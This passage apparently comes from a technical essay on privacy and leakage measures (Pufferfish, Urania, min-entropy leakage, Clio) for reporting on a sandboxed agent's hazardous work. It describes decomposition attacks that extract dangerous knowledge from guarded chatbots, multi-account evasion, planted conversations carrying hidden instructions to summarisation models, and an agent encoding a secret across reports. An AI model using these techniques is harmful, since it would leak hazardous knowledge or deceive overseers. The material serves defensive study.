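Kifer and Machanavajjhala responded with Pufferfish, a framework in which an expert states the assumptions openly. The expert lists the potential secrets, the pairs of secrets that readers must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions, each describing how the data might have arisen according to one kind of reader. For every listed pair, and every listed reader who considers both secrets possible, no report may be more than e^ε times as likely under one secret as under the other. If a reader thought one secret three times as likely as the other, the report can change that ratio by at most a factor of e^ε. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) emphasises, these probabilities cover the reader's uncertainty about the data as well as the added noise, whereas differential privacy counts only the noise.

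The pairs can hide one fact while revealing a related one. In one of the framework's examples, a curator prevents readers from telling whether Bob has cancer or AIDS but lets them learn that he is ill. A sandbox operator could likewise pair "only method A works" with "only method B works" but leave "something works" and "nothing works" unpaired. The overseer could then learn that the project had succeeded without learning how. If success is too dangerous to reveal, the operator can pair those last two statements as well.

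Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings describe a general way to set the noise, the Wasserstein mechanism. It compares how the answer would be distributed under each secret in a pair and scales the noise to the largest distance between the two distributions. Suppose method A succeeds in about 85 per cent of runs if it is the working method and 10 per cent if it isn't. The distance is then about 0.75, and at an epsilon of 0.5 the noise on A's success rate has a scale of 1.5, which is enough to hide the rate. The number of runs that crashed because of a full disk may have the same distribution whichever method works. If so, it needs no noise, and the overseer can see the exact figure. A sandbox full of hazardous content needs this treatment, and differential privacy does the opposite, blurring the crash count and publishing the success rate almost exactly.

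The protection then depends on the expert's assumptions. If method A's simulations also use more disk space, the crash count reveals something about the method, and the noise is calibrated to hide this only if the expert thought of it. Several later definitions require the expert to specify less.

| Definition | What it hides | What the operator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One entry | What counts as an entry |
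| Pufferfish | Chosen pairs of secrets | The pairs, and the beliefs of every reader to guard against |
| Dataset attribute privacy | A property of this dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients with a disease | How the attributes in each record are related |
| Distributional attribute privacy | A property of the process that produced the data | How that property influences everything released |
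| Summary statistic privacy | A chosen statistic | The data's distribution, and a measure of acceptable distortion |

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings introduced the two kinds of attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy suits a hospital that wants to hide how many of its own patients have a disease even though the national rate is public. Most protected facts call for distributional attribute privacy, because a fact such as "method A works" is true of the world and not just of one log. In one of their examples, which resembles a sandbox, the secret is whether a certain compound is added with probability 0.2 or 0.8 in a series of chemical trials.

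The Wasserstein mechanism can require an exponential number of comparisons, so there are also faster methods for special cases. The method for datasets works for averages of data that roughly follow a bell curve, and the method for distributions needs a map of which attributes depend on which. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) requires distributions only for the secret properties. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) replaces the ratio of probabilities with the chance that a worst-case attacker guesses the secret statistic, and trades this off against how much the release distorts the data.

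None of these is as easy to use as differential privacy. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) acknowledges that the general framework is hard to work with and that its flexibility makes noise methods difficult to derive. The framework guarantees no limit on what a reader can learn if that reader's beliefs are not on the expert's list, and Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn against listing only one set of beliefs. An overseer who reads reports for months needs a dependable way to add up what they reveal, but epsilons add up only under certain conditions. Researchers were still working on this problem in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026). As with an auditor's list of possibilities, somebody also has to write the list of secrets before the work begins, so the approach suits well-understood experiments best.

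### From noisy counts to sentences

Random noise can't be added to a sentence in any obvious way, so systems that produce differentially private text add noise to numbers first and have a language model write from the results. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, the text keeps the privacy guarantee of the noisy numbers as long as the model doesn't also see the original data.

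Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *URANIA* to summarise conversations with chatbots. They wanted an alternative to Anthropic's Clio, whose safeguards rely on instructions to language models and come with no proof of privacy. In their system, Urania, a language model writes a one-sentence summary of each conversation, and a second program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations end up close together. A differentially private clustering algorithm then finds the centres of the main groups. It outputs only the centres, because a list of which conversation belongs to which group would expose individual conversations.

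Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. It samples some conversations from each remaining group, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The limit of five caps the sensitivity. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another language model then writes the group's summary from those keywords alone. Occasionally the noise pushes an empty group over the threshold, and Urania gives it random keywords to hide that it is empty.

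The clustering, the group sizes and the keyword counts each have an epsilon, and these three values add together. Having thousands of groups doesn't increase the total, because each conversation belongs to only one. The keyword list also needs protection, unless it comes from public data. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a similar pipeline without noise also appeared in Urania's summaries. The totals below include an epsilon of 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

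| Total epsilon | Label in the study | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No privacy | 91% |
| 17 | Very low privacy | 72% |
| 14 | Low privacy | 46% |
| 8 | Medium privacy | 27% |
| 5 | High privacy | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows a reader's odds to change by a factor of 148, and it loses most of the topics. Liu and colleagues mainly attribute this loss to the clustering, which produced about 3,700 groups at the loosest setting and 300 at the strictest. A better clustering algorithm might help.

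Language models acting as judges preferred the private summaries in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) suggest that general, frequent keywords make summaries more focused. The examples don't support this well. One user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, and the ordinary pipeline filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania, the private pipeline, filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When the judges scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the lost detail.

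They also tested for leaks by running 200 trials of a simple detector, which used the summaries to judge whether a small set of invented conversations included a sensitive medical one, as half the sets did. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the ordinary pipeline, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu take this as evidence of significantly stronger protection, but with 200 trials, chance alone moves such a score by about 0.04. The test also used an epsilon of 21, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a billion. The case for Urania rests on its proof, which guarantees little protection unless epsilon is small.

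The proof covers one conversation at a time, so someone who has fifty conversations about the same illness gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work. This limit is more serious for an agent's run logs, because Urania keeps common details and drops only rare ones. If most of the successful runs mention a ceramic coating and the keyword list includes it, "ceramic coating" is the kind of phrase that would reach the summary.

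### Fixing the vocabulary first

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) describes a method that keeps the system from choosing its own topics. A list of concepts is fixed from public or separate data before any program opens the protected records. For each record, the system then spreads a total weight of at most 1 over a few concepts (three in the main tests). It adds up the weights, adds noise, and releases a "semantic plan" containing the ten highest-scoring concepts and their noisy totals. To protect whole users, it first adds up everything each user contributed and scales the result down to a fixed maximum.

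A language model writes the summary from the plan, and a checking program rejects drafts that mention other concepts, misstate a number or get a ranking wrong. If every draft fails, the system fills in a template. Razeghi added the check because post-processing guarantees privacy but not accuracy. A model can turn a private plan into a false summary without weakening anyone's protection, and a false summary may be worse for an overseer than a leak.

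Razeghi tested the method at an epsilon of 1 on consumer complaints, beauty product reviews and restaurant reviews, using 2,000 to 5,000 records each time. A language model scored the summaries for faithfulness to the released data. The semantic plans averaged 4.67 to 5 out of 5, compared with 3.67 to 4 for a reconstruction of Urania. For insight, the reconstruction did as well or slightly better. These results are weak evidence for the more elaborate system, because each average covers only three summaries and simple noisy keyword counts scored a perfect 5 for faithfulness. A clearer advantage of the semantic plans is that an overseer can compare reports from different months, because the concepts stay the same, whereas Urania forms new groups each time.

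A fixed vocabulary can also stop summaries from naming a protected fact, which noise can't do. If the operator leaves the coating off the list, no summary can name it, however many runs it appears in. Other concepts may still hint at it, and the overseer won't learn about any behaviour that nobody thought to list.

### Any question, with a noisy answer

Google has used a simpler design on real users' data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google analyses transcripts from users of the Recorder app on Pixel phones who have opted in. The phone encrypts each transcript and specifies which programs may process it. A small language model then sorts the transcripts into categories such as reminders or business meetings, inside hardware that hides its contents even from Google. The hardware releases only a noisy count for each category. The programs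 are open source, and outsiders can check that the published code is what runs.

The published example used an epsilon of 1, which protects a single upload from a device, according to the technical paper *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). Lagzdin and Ramage describe it less exactly as protection for each user. The two are the same only if each user uploads once in the period the counts cover.

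The paper shows that even a simple noisy count needs several safeguards. The system has to cap how much one upload can contribute, because no finite amount of noise could hide an unlimited contribution. Analysts can't see the data to choose the cap, so the system estimates it from a separate part of the data. That estimate needs noise too. Otherwise an attacker could surround Alice's upload with 99 invented ones, chosen so that the cap, and therefore the amount of noise, depended on what Alice had uploaded. The system also keeps a protected record of how often it has used each upload, and erasing that record also destroys the decryption keys. Cheu and colleagues state that the system does not yet protect against leaks through timing, memory access or the length of encrypted data.

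In the June 2026 talk *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon summed up the design as "Any prompt in, DP histogram out". Analysts can change the question as often as they like, because the noise protects each upload whatever they ask. That freedom is a problem for hazardous content, since an analyst could ask which method succeeded in each sandboxed run and get counts accurate to within a few runs. Tandon's slides also include a made-up category, an alien encounter, that is too rare for the system to release. In a sandbox, the rare category might be the one run in which the agent tried to escape, and the overseer would not learn of it.

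## Measuring leakage when the secret is dangerous knowledge

Epsilon limits how far a report can shift a reader's odds about a single entry, but an operator guarding a fact needs to know how much closer a report brings a reader to that fact. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, have proposed several ways to measure this. They wanted a looser standard than noninterference, which allows no leakage and so excludes many useful programs. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a password checker, which has to reject wrong passwords even though each rejection rules out one possible password.

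### Bits, entropy and a single guess

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so the secret in the running example holds 10 bits. This assumes the reader already has the catalogue. Someone without it would need the whole specification, which is far longer than 10 bits.

When some designs are likelier than others, the usual measure of a reader's uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

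H = Σ p × log₂(1/p),

where p is the chance that the reader gives to each design and the sum runs over all of them. Shannon leakage is the entropy before the report minus the average entropy after it. If the agent reports which half of the catalogue contains the winner, the entropy falls from 10 bits to 9, so 1 bit leaks. Naming the eight designs that passed the early screen leaks 7 bits.

Smith showed that this average can mislead badly. Smith's example, scaled down to the catalogue, compares two reporting rules. Under the quarter rule, the agent reports which quarter of the catalogue contains the winner. Under the jackpot rule, the agent names the winner if its catalogue number is a multiple of eight, and otherwise reports only that the number is not a multiple of eight.

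| Measure | No report | Quarter rule | Jackpot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 0 | 2 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Chance that a single guess is right | 0.1% | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 | 2 bits | 7 bits |
| Chance of finding the winner in 256 tests | 25% | 100% | 37.5% |

The jackpot rule has the lower Shannon leakage of the two, yet it reveals the winner one time in eight. Smith therefore proposed looking only at the reader's best guess. The vulnerability of a secret is the chance that this guess is right, averaged over the possible reports. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the report raises that chance. The jackpot rule raises it from 1 in 1,024 to 129 in 1,024, a factor of 129, so its min-entropy leakage is about 7 bits.

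The last row of the table reverses the ranking again. A reader who can build only one device gains far more from the jackpot rule, while a laboratory that can test 256 designs is certain to succeed under the quarter rule. Smith met the same difficulty and doubted that a single number could describe every kind of threat. Shannon leakage measures how many yes-or-no questions a report saves on average, and min-entropy leakage measures how much it helps someone who gets one try.

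### Counting the possible reports

A practical advantage of min-entropy leakage is that an operator can limit it without understanding the reports, by limiting how many different reports are possible. With n possible reports, the reader's chance of guessing the winning design is at most n times what it would be without a report. To see why, consider one possible report and the design the reader would guess after seeing it. The probability that this report arrives and that design is the winner is at most the probability that the design is the winner, which is at most the reader's best chance without a report. Adding these probabilities over all n reports gives the bound.

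If the agent must choose its report from eight fixed sentences, at most 3 bits leak, and the chance that the reader's best guess is right rises from 1 in 1,024 to at most 8 in 1,024. This bound holds however the agent chooses, even if it uses the sentences as a code. Smith proved that the leakage is exactly the logarithm of the number of outputs when the winner alone determines the sentence, every sentence is used, and all designs start out equally likely.

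The operator has to count everything a reader can tell apart. If the agent can send one of eight sentences, a missing report is a ninth output. If it can also choose which of 30 days to report on, the eight sentences become 240 outputs, or almost 8 bits.

Because the bound is an average, it allows some very revealing sentences. If one of the eight sentences is "design 17 works" and the agent is honest, a reader who receives it knows for certain which design works, but that happens in only one of 1,024 cases. Smith considered judging a system by its most revealing output, but objected that a password checker would then look as bad as a program that prints the password. That objection is fair for passwords, but an operator with hazardous content might still prefer to remove the sentence from the list.

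Repetition uses up the protection quickly. Four reports drawn from the same eight sentences can form 4,096 different sequences, more than enough to identify one design among 1,024. How much the reports reveal depends on the questions they answer, as Smith illustrates by comparing password checking with binary search. Each yes-or-no answer leaks at most 1 bit by itself. Asking "Is it this one?" about ten designs in turn raises the overseer's chance of a correct guess only to 11 in 1,024, while asking ten times whether the winning design is in the first half of the remaining list identifies it.

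Free text has no useful bound of this kind. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 270-token report can carry up to about 4,500 bits. Shortening the report doesn't help, because a single freely chosen token could identify the winner. An ordinary report of that length may leak nothing, if the agent would have written the same words whichever design had won, but the operator can't tell this from its length.

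### Harm as a gain function

A guess can be dangerous without being exactly right. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the analyst state what each guess is worth. A gain function g(w, x) gives the reader's benefit from acting on guess w when the true secret is x. The reader picks the w with the highest expected gain, and g-leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the report raises that expected gain. If a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. The gain function can also reward a close guess, a guess at part of the secret or one of its properties, or success within a set number of tries. The last row of the table used a gain function of this kind, which counted a shortlist of 256 designs as a success if it included the winner.

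For hazardous content, the gain function can measure harm. Suppose the catalogue consists of 128 families of eight similar designs, and any other design in the winner's family does half as much damage as the winner. If the winner's harm counts as 1, the reader's best guess before any report has an expected harm of 0.0044. If the agent names the winning family, the expected harm rises to 0.56. A gain function that counted only exact hits would give 0.125 instead. The leakage is 7 bits with both gain functions, because each figure is 128 times its starting value. An operator who wants to limit damage should therefore limit the expected harm as well as the number of bits.

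The same argument extends the counting bound to any non-negative gain function. If a summary must be one of eight fixed sentences, reading it can multiply the expected harm by at most eight, whatever the reader believed beforehand and however the operator scores near misses.

The bound no longer holds once the reader has to spend effort on the search, and even a one-bit report can then create an idea hazard. Suppose the outsider who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that any of the designs worked values success as much as 5,000 tests. Searching the catalogue would take nearly 1,000 tests on average, for an expected return worth 250, so the outsider doesn't start and gains nothing. The agent then reports either "one design works" or "none works". If one works, the search takes about 512 tests and the return is worth 5,000. Averaged over both reports, the outsider's expected gain rises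 from zero to the value of about 224 tests. Under the bound, two possible reports could at most double the gain, which would have left it at zero.

### Harmless answers that add up

Leakage measures came into AI safety through chatbots. Developers usually test a chatbot by checking whether anyone can make it produce a forbidden text. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) calls an attacker who tries to do this a security adversary. An inferential adversary wants the knowledge and doesn't care which texts it comes from. They can collect answers that are each harmless and work out the dangerous conclusion elsewhere, so a filter that examines one answer at a time may find nothing to block.

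Glukhov and colleagues measure success by impermissible information leakage. If a reader's confidence in the dangerous answer rises from p to p′, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′/p).

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the reader has become, and the factor p′ gives more weight to readers who end up confident. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent are both ninefold, but the first leaks 2.85 bits and the second 0.03. When several answers would be dangerous, the measure adds up their leakages and leaves out the other answers. If a reader becomes certain that no method works, and the operator considers that safe to know, the measure records no leak, whereas Shannon leakage would count it in full.

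They then define information censorship as a guarantee. The operator specifies a limit ε, a number of questions k and the set of beliefs that attackers might start with. The guarantee holds if no attacker with any of those beliefs, asking any k questions, can expect to extract more than ε of impermissible information. (This ε is an amount of information, not the epsilon of differential privacy.)

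Checking every combination of k questions is infeasible, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the total leakage from the leakage of each answer. If each answer alone leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero if the secret fully determines every answer, or if the answers are independent of each other once the secret is fixed. Otherwise it can be larger than kε. Suppose the agent's Monday report contains a random number between 0 and 1,023. On Tuesday the agent reports that number plus the winner's catalogue number, minus 1,024 if the sum exceeds 1,023. Either number alone leaks nothing, but subtracting Monday's from Tuesday's gives the winner, so the dependence term is the full 10 bits. In differential privacy, the epsilons add up without such a term, provided that each release uses fresh noise. An operator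 who relies on Glukhov and colleagues' theorem has to control the randomness in the reports as well as their content.

### One answer in ten

To show that information censorship is achievable, Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism based on randomised response, a survey technique in which chance decides whether a person's real answer counts. The operator calculates the most that any single response could leak. The exit releases each response with a probability equal to the leakage limit divided by that worst case, and otherwise sends a blank. If the worst case is 5 bits and the limit is 0.5, a response passes one time in ten. Because the draw doesn't depend on the content, a blank reveals nothing, unlike a refusal from an auditor who has seen the answer.

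The expected leakage is now 0.5 bits, but one time in ten the full 5 bits leak. In the running example, a 5-bit response could narrow the field from 1,024 designs to 32. Averaged over blanks and releases, the chance of a correct guess rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 4 in 1,024. That is 2 bits of min-entropy leakage, four times the stated limit. Smith's criticism of Shannon leakage applies here too, because the average can be small even when an occasional leak is disastrous. A limit on expected leakage is therefore a weak guarantee for a secret that does its damage the first time it gets out.

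Repeating a question weakens it further. An overseer who asks the same question ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. As with noise, the operator could make one random draw per question and reuse it, but would then need to recognise when a question had been reworded.

If blank responses are worthless to honest users, a mechanism that passes one response in ten leaves them with a tenth of the value. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit for every mechanism that keeps the leakage of each response within ε. A response can give an honest user at most ε of useful information, plus two allowances. One is for anything the user would still be uncertain about after learning the answer to the dangerous question. The other is for information that makes an attacker more confident of a harmless answer.

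They conclude that proper defences will inevitably make models less useful. That seems right for a chatbot, which has to answer whatever people ask, but an overseer's questions can be much narrower. If the overseer asks which design won, the allowances are zero, and no mechanism can provide more than 0.5 bits. If the overseer asks whether the agent ran every test in the protocol, and the answer is unrelated to which design won, the allowance for remaining uncertainty covers the whole answer and the limit doesn't make it less useful. Questions between these two extremes are harder to handle. For example, an overseer who asks whether the agent drew the right conclusion from its data can hardly judge the reply without seeing evidence that points to the winner.

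### Measurements on chatbots

Glukhov and colleagues also measured leakage from a real model. They gave two small language models multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and measured each one's confidence in the right answer before and after it consulted a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, through safety filters. The average leakage was 0.95 in biology and 0.48 in chemistry for one small model, and 0.59 and 0.38 for the other. They don't state the base of the logarithm in their measure, but on a question with four options, going from equal confidence in each to certainty in the right one would score 2 in bits, or 1.39 in natural logarithms. A standard jailbreak, which tries to trick a model into answering questions it would normally refuse, leaked less in all four comparisons, though one of the differences could easily be due to chance.

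These figures come from 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions and from models at least two generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with what the reader could already do remains more useful, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built it into a benchmark in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone. They selected fifty biology questions that the weak models got wrong and the guarded models usually refused. Attackers who asked GPT-5 directly got the right answer 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for those who asked it for harmless-looking parts and combined the replies.

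Brown and colleagues found it promising to monitor each user's requests over time instead of one by one. This is similar to auditing the queries made to a database, and both depend on knowing who is asking. The total leakage matters, as it did in the four reports built from eight sentences. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) finds that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the leakage per query.

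### Readers who pool their answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who uses several accounts that the service can't connect. For example, three accounts might each request one harmless component. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one person who puts the components together. The service receives identical requests in both cases, so any rule based on those requests treats the cases identically. More computing power or better text classifiers can't help, because the service still wouldn't know who receives the answers.

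The service can still protect itself by blocking components, but this also blocks honest people who want the same ones. Sun and colleagues calculated exactly how many honest requests an ideal defender must refuse for a given level of protection, assuming the defender knows what every request provides and the attacker gets only one attempt. If the defender can't distinguish the attacker's account from honest ones, each extra unit of protection requires the same number of additional honest refusals. For their 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests, stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5 per cent of the honest requests. Fewer refusals are needed if honest users keep returning through recognisable accounts, since the defender can then treat newcomers with more suspicion. Retries remove that advantage, because at any fixed low rate of refusals, the attacker's chance of success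 approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

They also tested ten policies, including one that knew exactly what each request provided. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1 per cent of honest requests for the same components and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or went over those limits. On task types the defences had not seen, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt, and all had by the second.

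A sandbox operator is better placed to limit leakage than a public chatbot service. Sun and colleagues list three ways to avoid their result: identifying users reliably, making new identities hard to obtain, and controlling how people use the answers. An operator with a dozen named overseers already has the first two. Overseers can still pool what they know, so the operator has to count all their reports together. If the secret is 10 bits long and each report is one of eight fixed sentences, each report can leak up to 3 bits, and the counting bound guarantees nothing from the fourth report on. Oversight that lasts for months therefore needs reports that don't depend on the secret, because small leaks eventually add up to the whole secret.

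### Whose beliefs, and which worst case

All of these measures except the counting bound depend on what the reader believed beforehand. Those beliefs are usually assumed to match the true probabilities, but readers can be wrong. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that design 3 is the winner and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the others. The agent then reports that design 3 failed. The reader's entropy jumps from 1.5 bits to 10, so by the Shannon measure the reader has lost information. But the reader now thinks the real winner is ten times as likely as before, and will stop wasting effort on design 3. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, concluded that measures of uncertainty are inadequate when an attacker's assumptions may be false, and modelled how the attacker's beliefs change instead. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone later combined this approach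 with min-entropy leakage to deal with readers whose background knowledge is inaccurate, misleading or out of date.

This measurement still requires an estimate of the adversary's beliefs. Glukhov and colleagues use the probabilities that a small language model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. Brown and colleagues use a weak model's score. Both are sensible stand-ins for an amateur with a laptop, though they go out of date whenever somebody releases a better free model. Neither represents a state weapons programme, whose knowledge the operator can't test and would probably underestimate. Real hazards also don't come as multiple-choice questions with one correct answer.

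A deeper problem is that information theory assumes a reader with unlimited reasoning ability. Smith acknowledges that this is a worst-case view, under which an encrypted copy of the winner's name counts as a full leak even if nobody could ever decipher it. This errs on the side of caution, but for hazardous knowledge the same assumption can also hide a leak. Suppose published data already determine which design is best, but finding it takes two years of expert calculation. Shannon and min-entropy leakage are both zero when the agent reports the result, because an ideal reader would have known it already, even though the report saves a real reader two years. Measuring what a particular model or person can do before and after seeing the report, as the chatbot experiments do, captures this saving, but only for the readers tested.

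The randomised mechanism also needs a worst-case figure across every possible question and every listed belief. For free text, nobody can search that space. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that filtering a model's outputs by meaning is undecidable in general (no program can always get it right), because an attacker can rebuild a forbidden answer from permitted pieces. An operator who puts the worst case at 5 bits is therefore guessing, and if the true figure is 10, the real leakage is twice the limit.

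The calculation is feasible when the list of possible reports is fixed. With eight sentences and 1,024 designs, the operator needs 8,192 probabilities, each showing how often the agent would send a given sentence if a given design had won. The operator could estimate these by running the agent on invented data with a different winner each time, and then calculate the leakage for any gain function and any starting beliefs. If the agent might behave differently on real data, the estimates prove little, and the operator has to rely on the limit that follows from having only eight possible sentences.

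## Summaries written by language models

The counting bound works because the agent has only eight sentences to choose from, but most overseers would rather read free-form prose. The usual way to provide it is to have a language model summarise the private material, instruct it to leave out anything sensitive, and add further checks in case it doesn't. The best documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Clio summarises what people do with the chatbot Claude, so the secrets it handles belong to users, but a sandbox operator who wanted readable reports on an agent's work would probably build something similar.

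In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to rich written descriptions. They instead used several imperfect layers of protection and measured how much private information got through.

### From conversations to descriptions

Clio first has a small, cheap model answer a question about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for, in at most two sentences. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out contact details, names, locations and all other proper nouns. This stage is meant to remove direct identifiers, and the later stages work from these short answers instead of the conversations.

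As in Urania, another program then turns the answers into lists of numbers and sorts similar ones into clusters. Clustering deletes no data, but after this step Clio describes groups instead of individuals. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of clusters it uses, because publishing it would show how much coordinated misuse could go unnoticed.

Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. This applies the minimum count from health-data checking to text, and is meant to remove unusual conversations whose description might identify one person.

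For each remaining cluster, a larger model writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description. It reads 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. According to Tamkin and colleagues, this model also has instructions to omit private information.

Finally, another prompted model audits each description, rating how closely it could identify someone from 1 (most identifying) to 5. A 3 means the details might narrow the field to a few thousand people. Clio removes anything rated 1 or 2, which should catch identifying details the earlier stages missed.

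Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the short answers. None of the final descriptions scored 3 or lower. However, the same auditor made these measurements, so the results depend on its accuracy. It was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, but the team had created the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. The test is therefore good evidence that the auditor detects names, but much weaker evidence that it detects descriptions that identify somebody through a combination of ordinary facts.

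### Summaries that quote

A simpler tool might summarise a cluster by quoting a few typical conversations. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much this leaks. Mehta generated 3,000 one-message conversations on 24 topics and planted traceable strings, including fake email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases, at a rate of 60 per cent. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each one with examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 leaked at least one.

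Nearly every summary exposed somebody, even though only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (less than 3 per cent) leaked. An operator who looked only at that overall rate might think the summaries were fairly safe.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used a program to redact text that matched certain patterns. Nothing leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. This is weaker evidence for the defences than it seems, because the redaction patterns covered strings like the planted ones. Mehta also tested the two defences only together, so the minimum cluster size may have contributed little.

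The benchmark also counts only exact copies. Mehta notes that pattern matching would miss a description of someone as a developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup on 15 January, and so would the benchmark. Clio paraphrases instead of quoting, so a test for exact copies could find nothing even if Clio's descriptions identified people.

### Planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested paraphrased summaries against an attacker who can also add conversations to the data. They built their own copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In each of 100 trials, they added an invented conversation that mentioned a patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history. The attacker knew the age, the gender and one symptom, and tried to pick out the disease the patient had had from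 a list of possible diseases.

The attacker submitted conversations that were likely to be clustered with the patient's and contained hidden instructions for the models in the pipeline. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49, so the cluster is published only if the patient's conversation joins it. The minimum is meant to hide the patient among 49 other people, but it fails here because the attacker knows the other 49 conversations are fake.

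Annamalai and colleagues tried this with four families of models. In one version, the attacker used a language model to interpret the summaries and always named a disease. In a more cautious version, the attacker searched the summaries for matching words and answered only if it found a disease.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Correct when always answering | Share of patients the cautious attacker answered for | Correct when the cautious attacker answered |
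|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

A language model that knew only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly 22 per cent of the time. The first column of results includes such guesses, because an attacker who found nothing in the summaries guessed anyway. For Claude, the model family that Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for, 17 per cent is therefore a better measure of what the summaries revealed than 39 per cent. The last column is more worrying because it shows that the attacker can tell which answers to trust, as in the census reconstruction.

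The attack became much less effective as the data grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version answered for 26 per cent of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000, and every answer it gave was correct. The 2 per cent is two patients out of 100, so the true rate could be well below 1 per cent or as high as 7. The copy also differed from the real Clio in ways that probably helped the attacker. It checked only the number of conversations in a cluster, while Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, and its first stage used a 2024 model that may have followed hidden instructions more readily than current models do.

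One objection is that Clio's instructions mention names, places and contact details but not diseases. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Tamkin and colleagues claimed a much broader kind of privacy. They also ran a second test, in which the secret was a random 24-character access key for an online service, which nobody could have guessed. With Claude models, the attacker recovered 56 of 100 keys. The invented users had asked the chatbot to reproduce their keys exactly, which may have made recovery easier, but the test shows that a paraphrasing pipeline can pass on a secret character by character.

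Annamalai and colleagues gave the automatic auditor 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease. It rated none of them as unacceptable and gave more than half a perfect 5. Using a stronger model as the auditor made no difference. The auditor's written reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common facts. Those reasons are correct, but unlike the attacker, the auditor was not considering a particular patient. Similarly, a checker without the table of weights would pass the figure of 412 grams.

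### Could anyone do this in practice?

After hearing from Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described several improvements it was exploring. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026), the company says planting conversations is possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider doesn't know a study's question in advance, or which weeks it will cover, because Anthropic publishes the dates only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and get past automatic and human review.

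Sampling is the strongest of these defences. If a study samples one conversation in every thousand, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample has to submit about 49,000. However many the attacker submits, the patient's own conversation still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled.

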